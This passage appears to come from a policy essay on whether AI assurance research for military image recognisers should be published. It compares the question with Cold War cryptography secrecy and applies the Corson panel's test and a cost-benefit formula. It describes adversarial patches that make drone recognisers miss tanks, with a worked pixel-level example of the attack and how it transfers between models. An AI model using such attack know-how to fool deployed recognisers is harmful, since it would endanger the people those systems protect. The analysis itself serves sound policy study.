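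The comparison is partly right, since an enemy could learn of a weakness from the paper and try to fix it, but an AI system is harder to repair. A foreign ministry that learned its cipher was weak could buy a better one. The PLA could retrain its recogniser on pictures that include the published adversarial patch, but someone could then design a different patch, and nobody has a general defence. American forces would therefore lose less from publication than the NSA feared losing from cryptography papers. The same difficulty of repair means that publishing an attack that works on American drones could leave them exposed for a long time.

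Attacks on AI also carry over less reliably from one system to another. Every machine that uses DES does the same arithmetic, and only the key differs, so an attack on one works on all of them. In the simple recogniser described earlier, an attacker who knew the weights hid a tank by changing each of 10,000 pixels by 0.01, which lowered the total from 50 to −50. A recogniser trained on different pictures would have different weights, so the same changes might not hide the tank from it.

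Suppose the attacker uses the same altered picture on a second recogniser, whose total also starts at 50 but whose weights match the first's on only 60 percent of the pixels. The changes lower the total by 60 on the 6,000 matching pixels and raise it by 40 on the rest, so it falls to 30 and the second recogniser still marks the tank. If 80 percent of the weights had matched, the total would have fallen to −10 and the attack would have worked. Real attacks often carry over between similar models, but an attacker who cannot get hold of the enemy's recogniser will not know until the battle whether the attack works.

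The two kinds of attack also differ in how often they can be used and how likely the target is to notice. The NSA could read a government's messages every day for years without anyone noticing. But an army would mostly use its patches in wartime, and the enemy might become suspicious after its drones had flown over a few tanks without marking them.

The case for secrecy is therefore strongest for attacks on a particular system that a military already uses. The National Academies panel would have kept those secret anyway, since it thought the government should classify any property of an actual weapon that would let an enemy develop countermeasures. The case is much weaker for attacks on general types of model, because the people who build and buy those models need to know about their flaws.

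### The Corson panel's test on three papers

The Corson panel thought the government should restrict university research only if the technology met four conditions. The three papers below are invented but typical of the three kinds of assurance research. All come from an American university, and China takes the place of the Soviet Union.

- **An attack.** The paper describes a printed patch that makes several common recognisers miss vehicles.
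- **A defence.** The paper presents a training method, with code, that doubles the amount of tampering a recogniser can withstand.
- **Testing guidance.** The paper explains how many pictures testers need for each kind of weather and terrain.

| The panel's condition | Attack | Defence | Testing guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The technology is developing rapidly and quick to apply | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
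| It has direct military uses, or has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
| It would give China a significant military advantage soon | Possibly | Possibly | Unlikely |
| The United States is the only source, or other sources are friendly and control it as securely | No | No | No |

**Speed.** Anyone could print the patch or run the training code on the day the paper came out. The testing guidance mostly applies established statistics, so it is closer to aircraft design, which the panel gave as an example of research that should stay open.

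Hiding vehicles from drones is a military use. The training method also has civilian uses, so it matters whether it counts as a production technique. It probably does, because it is a procedure for making a recogniser. The panel's reasoning fits AI badly here, because the panel believed that people could rarely learn such procedures from a paper, and this one comes as code that anyone can run. Testing is part of producing a weapon, but guidance on how many pictures to use in a test reveals little about how to make one.

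The patch could give China's military (the PLA) a real advantage if it worked on American drones already in service and the Americans could not retrain them quickly. The defence could also give the PLA a real advantage if it worked on the PLA's own pictures and tampering was the main thing limiting the PLA's drones. The guidance would help only after the PLA had collected the pictures, so it is unlikely to matter soon.

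**Other sources.** Chinese researchers work on all three subjects, and China will not control that research for the United States. All three papers fail this condition, so under the panel's test they should stay open.

That result depends on what counts as the "technology". When the American researchers finish the training method, they may be the only people who know it, even though Chinese laboratories are working on the same problem. If the condition applies to each result separately, almost any new discovery would meet it. The panel referred to information about a technology, which suggests it meant something broader than one result. But a test applied to the whole field could miss the single "blockbuster" paper that worried the NSA.

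### A numerical example

A simple formula shows how the value of a safer rival and the chance of independent discovery affect the decision. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. The value of publishing a paper, compared with keeping it secret, is:

B + s − (1 − q)h

B is the home country's gain from using the research, s is its gain from having a safer rival, h is the harm from a stronger rival, and q is the chance that the rival would find the result anyway. Publication does harm only if the rival would not have found the result otherwise, so the formula multiplies h by 1 − q.

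Suppose B is 4, h is 10 and q is 0.3, so the expected harm from either paper is 0.7 × 10 = 7. A cipher paper does nothing to make a rival safer, so its s is 0 and it scores 4 − 7 = −3. If an assurance paper has an s of 3, it scores 4 + 3 − 7 = 0.

| | q = 0.3 | q = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Cipher paper (s = 0) | −3 | 1 |
| Assurance paper (s = 3) | 0 | 4 |

With these numbers, publishing the cipher paper is worthwhile only if the rival has more than a 60 percent chance of finding the result anyway. For the assurance paper, the threshold is 30 percent.

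The formula overstates the value of assurance papers in one respect. If the rival would have found the result anyway, it would also have become safer anyway, so that gain should not count as a benefit of publication. Multiplying s by 1 − q as well lowers the assurance paper's scores to −0.9 and 1.9. It still scores higher than the cipher paper, but it is no longer worth publishing when q is 0.3.

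In another respect, the formula may be too harsh on the assurance paper. It assumes that both papers do the same harm, but a rival needs data and test sites to make full use of the assurance paper. If this need halved h to 5, the assurance paper would score 2.6 when q is 0.3, even with the correction to s.

The value of s could also be negative. A government that trusts its drones may be more willing to start a war with them, and the harm from that could outweigh the benefit of fewer accidents.

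The formula also leaves out when a rival finds a result and includes only whether it does. A rival that finds a result three years late has still gone without it for three years. The formula also leaves out the rival's response, such as closing its own journals, and what other countries or criminals do with the paper.

Finally, an average can hide one very harmful paper. Suppose 99 of 100 cipher papers do no harm and the last one does 1,000 units of harm, which gives the same average h of 10. With q at 0.3, the harmless papers score 4 each, or 396 in total, and the dangerous one scores 4 − 700 = −696. Publishing all 100 scores −300, and keeping them all secret scores zero. Withholding only the dangerous paper would score 396, but the government would need reviewers who could recognise it.
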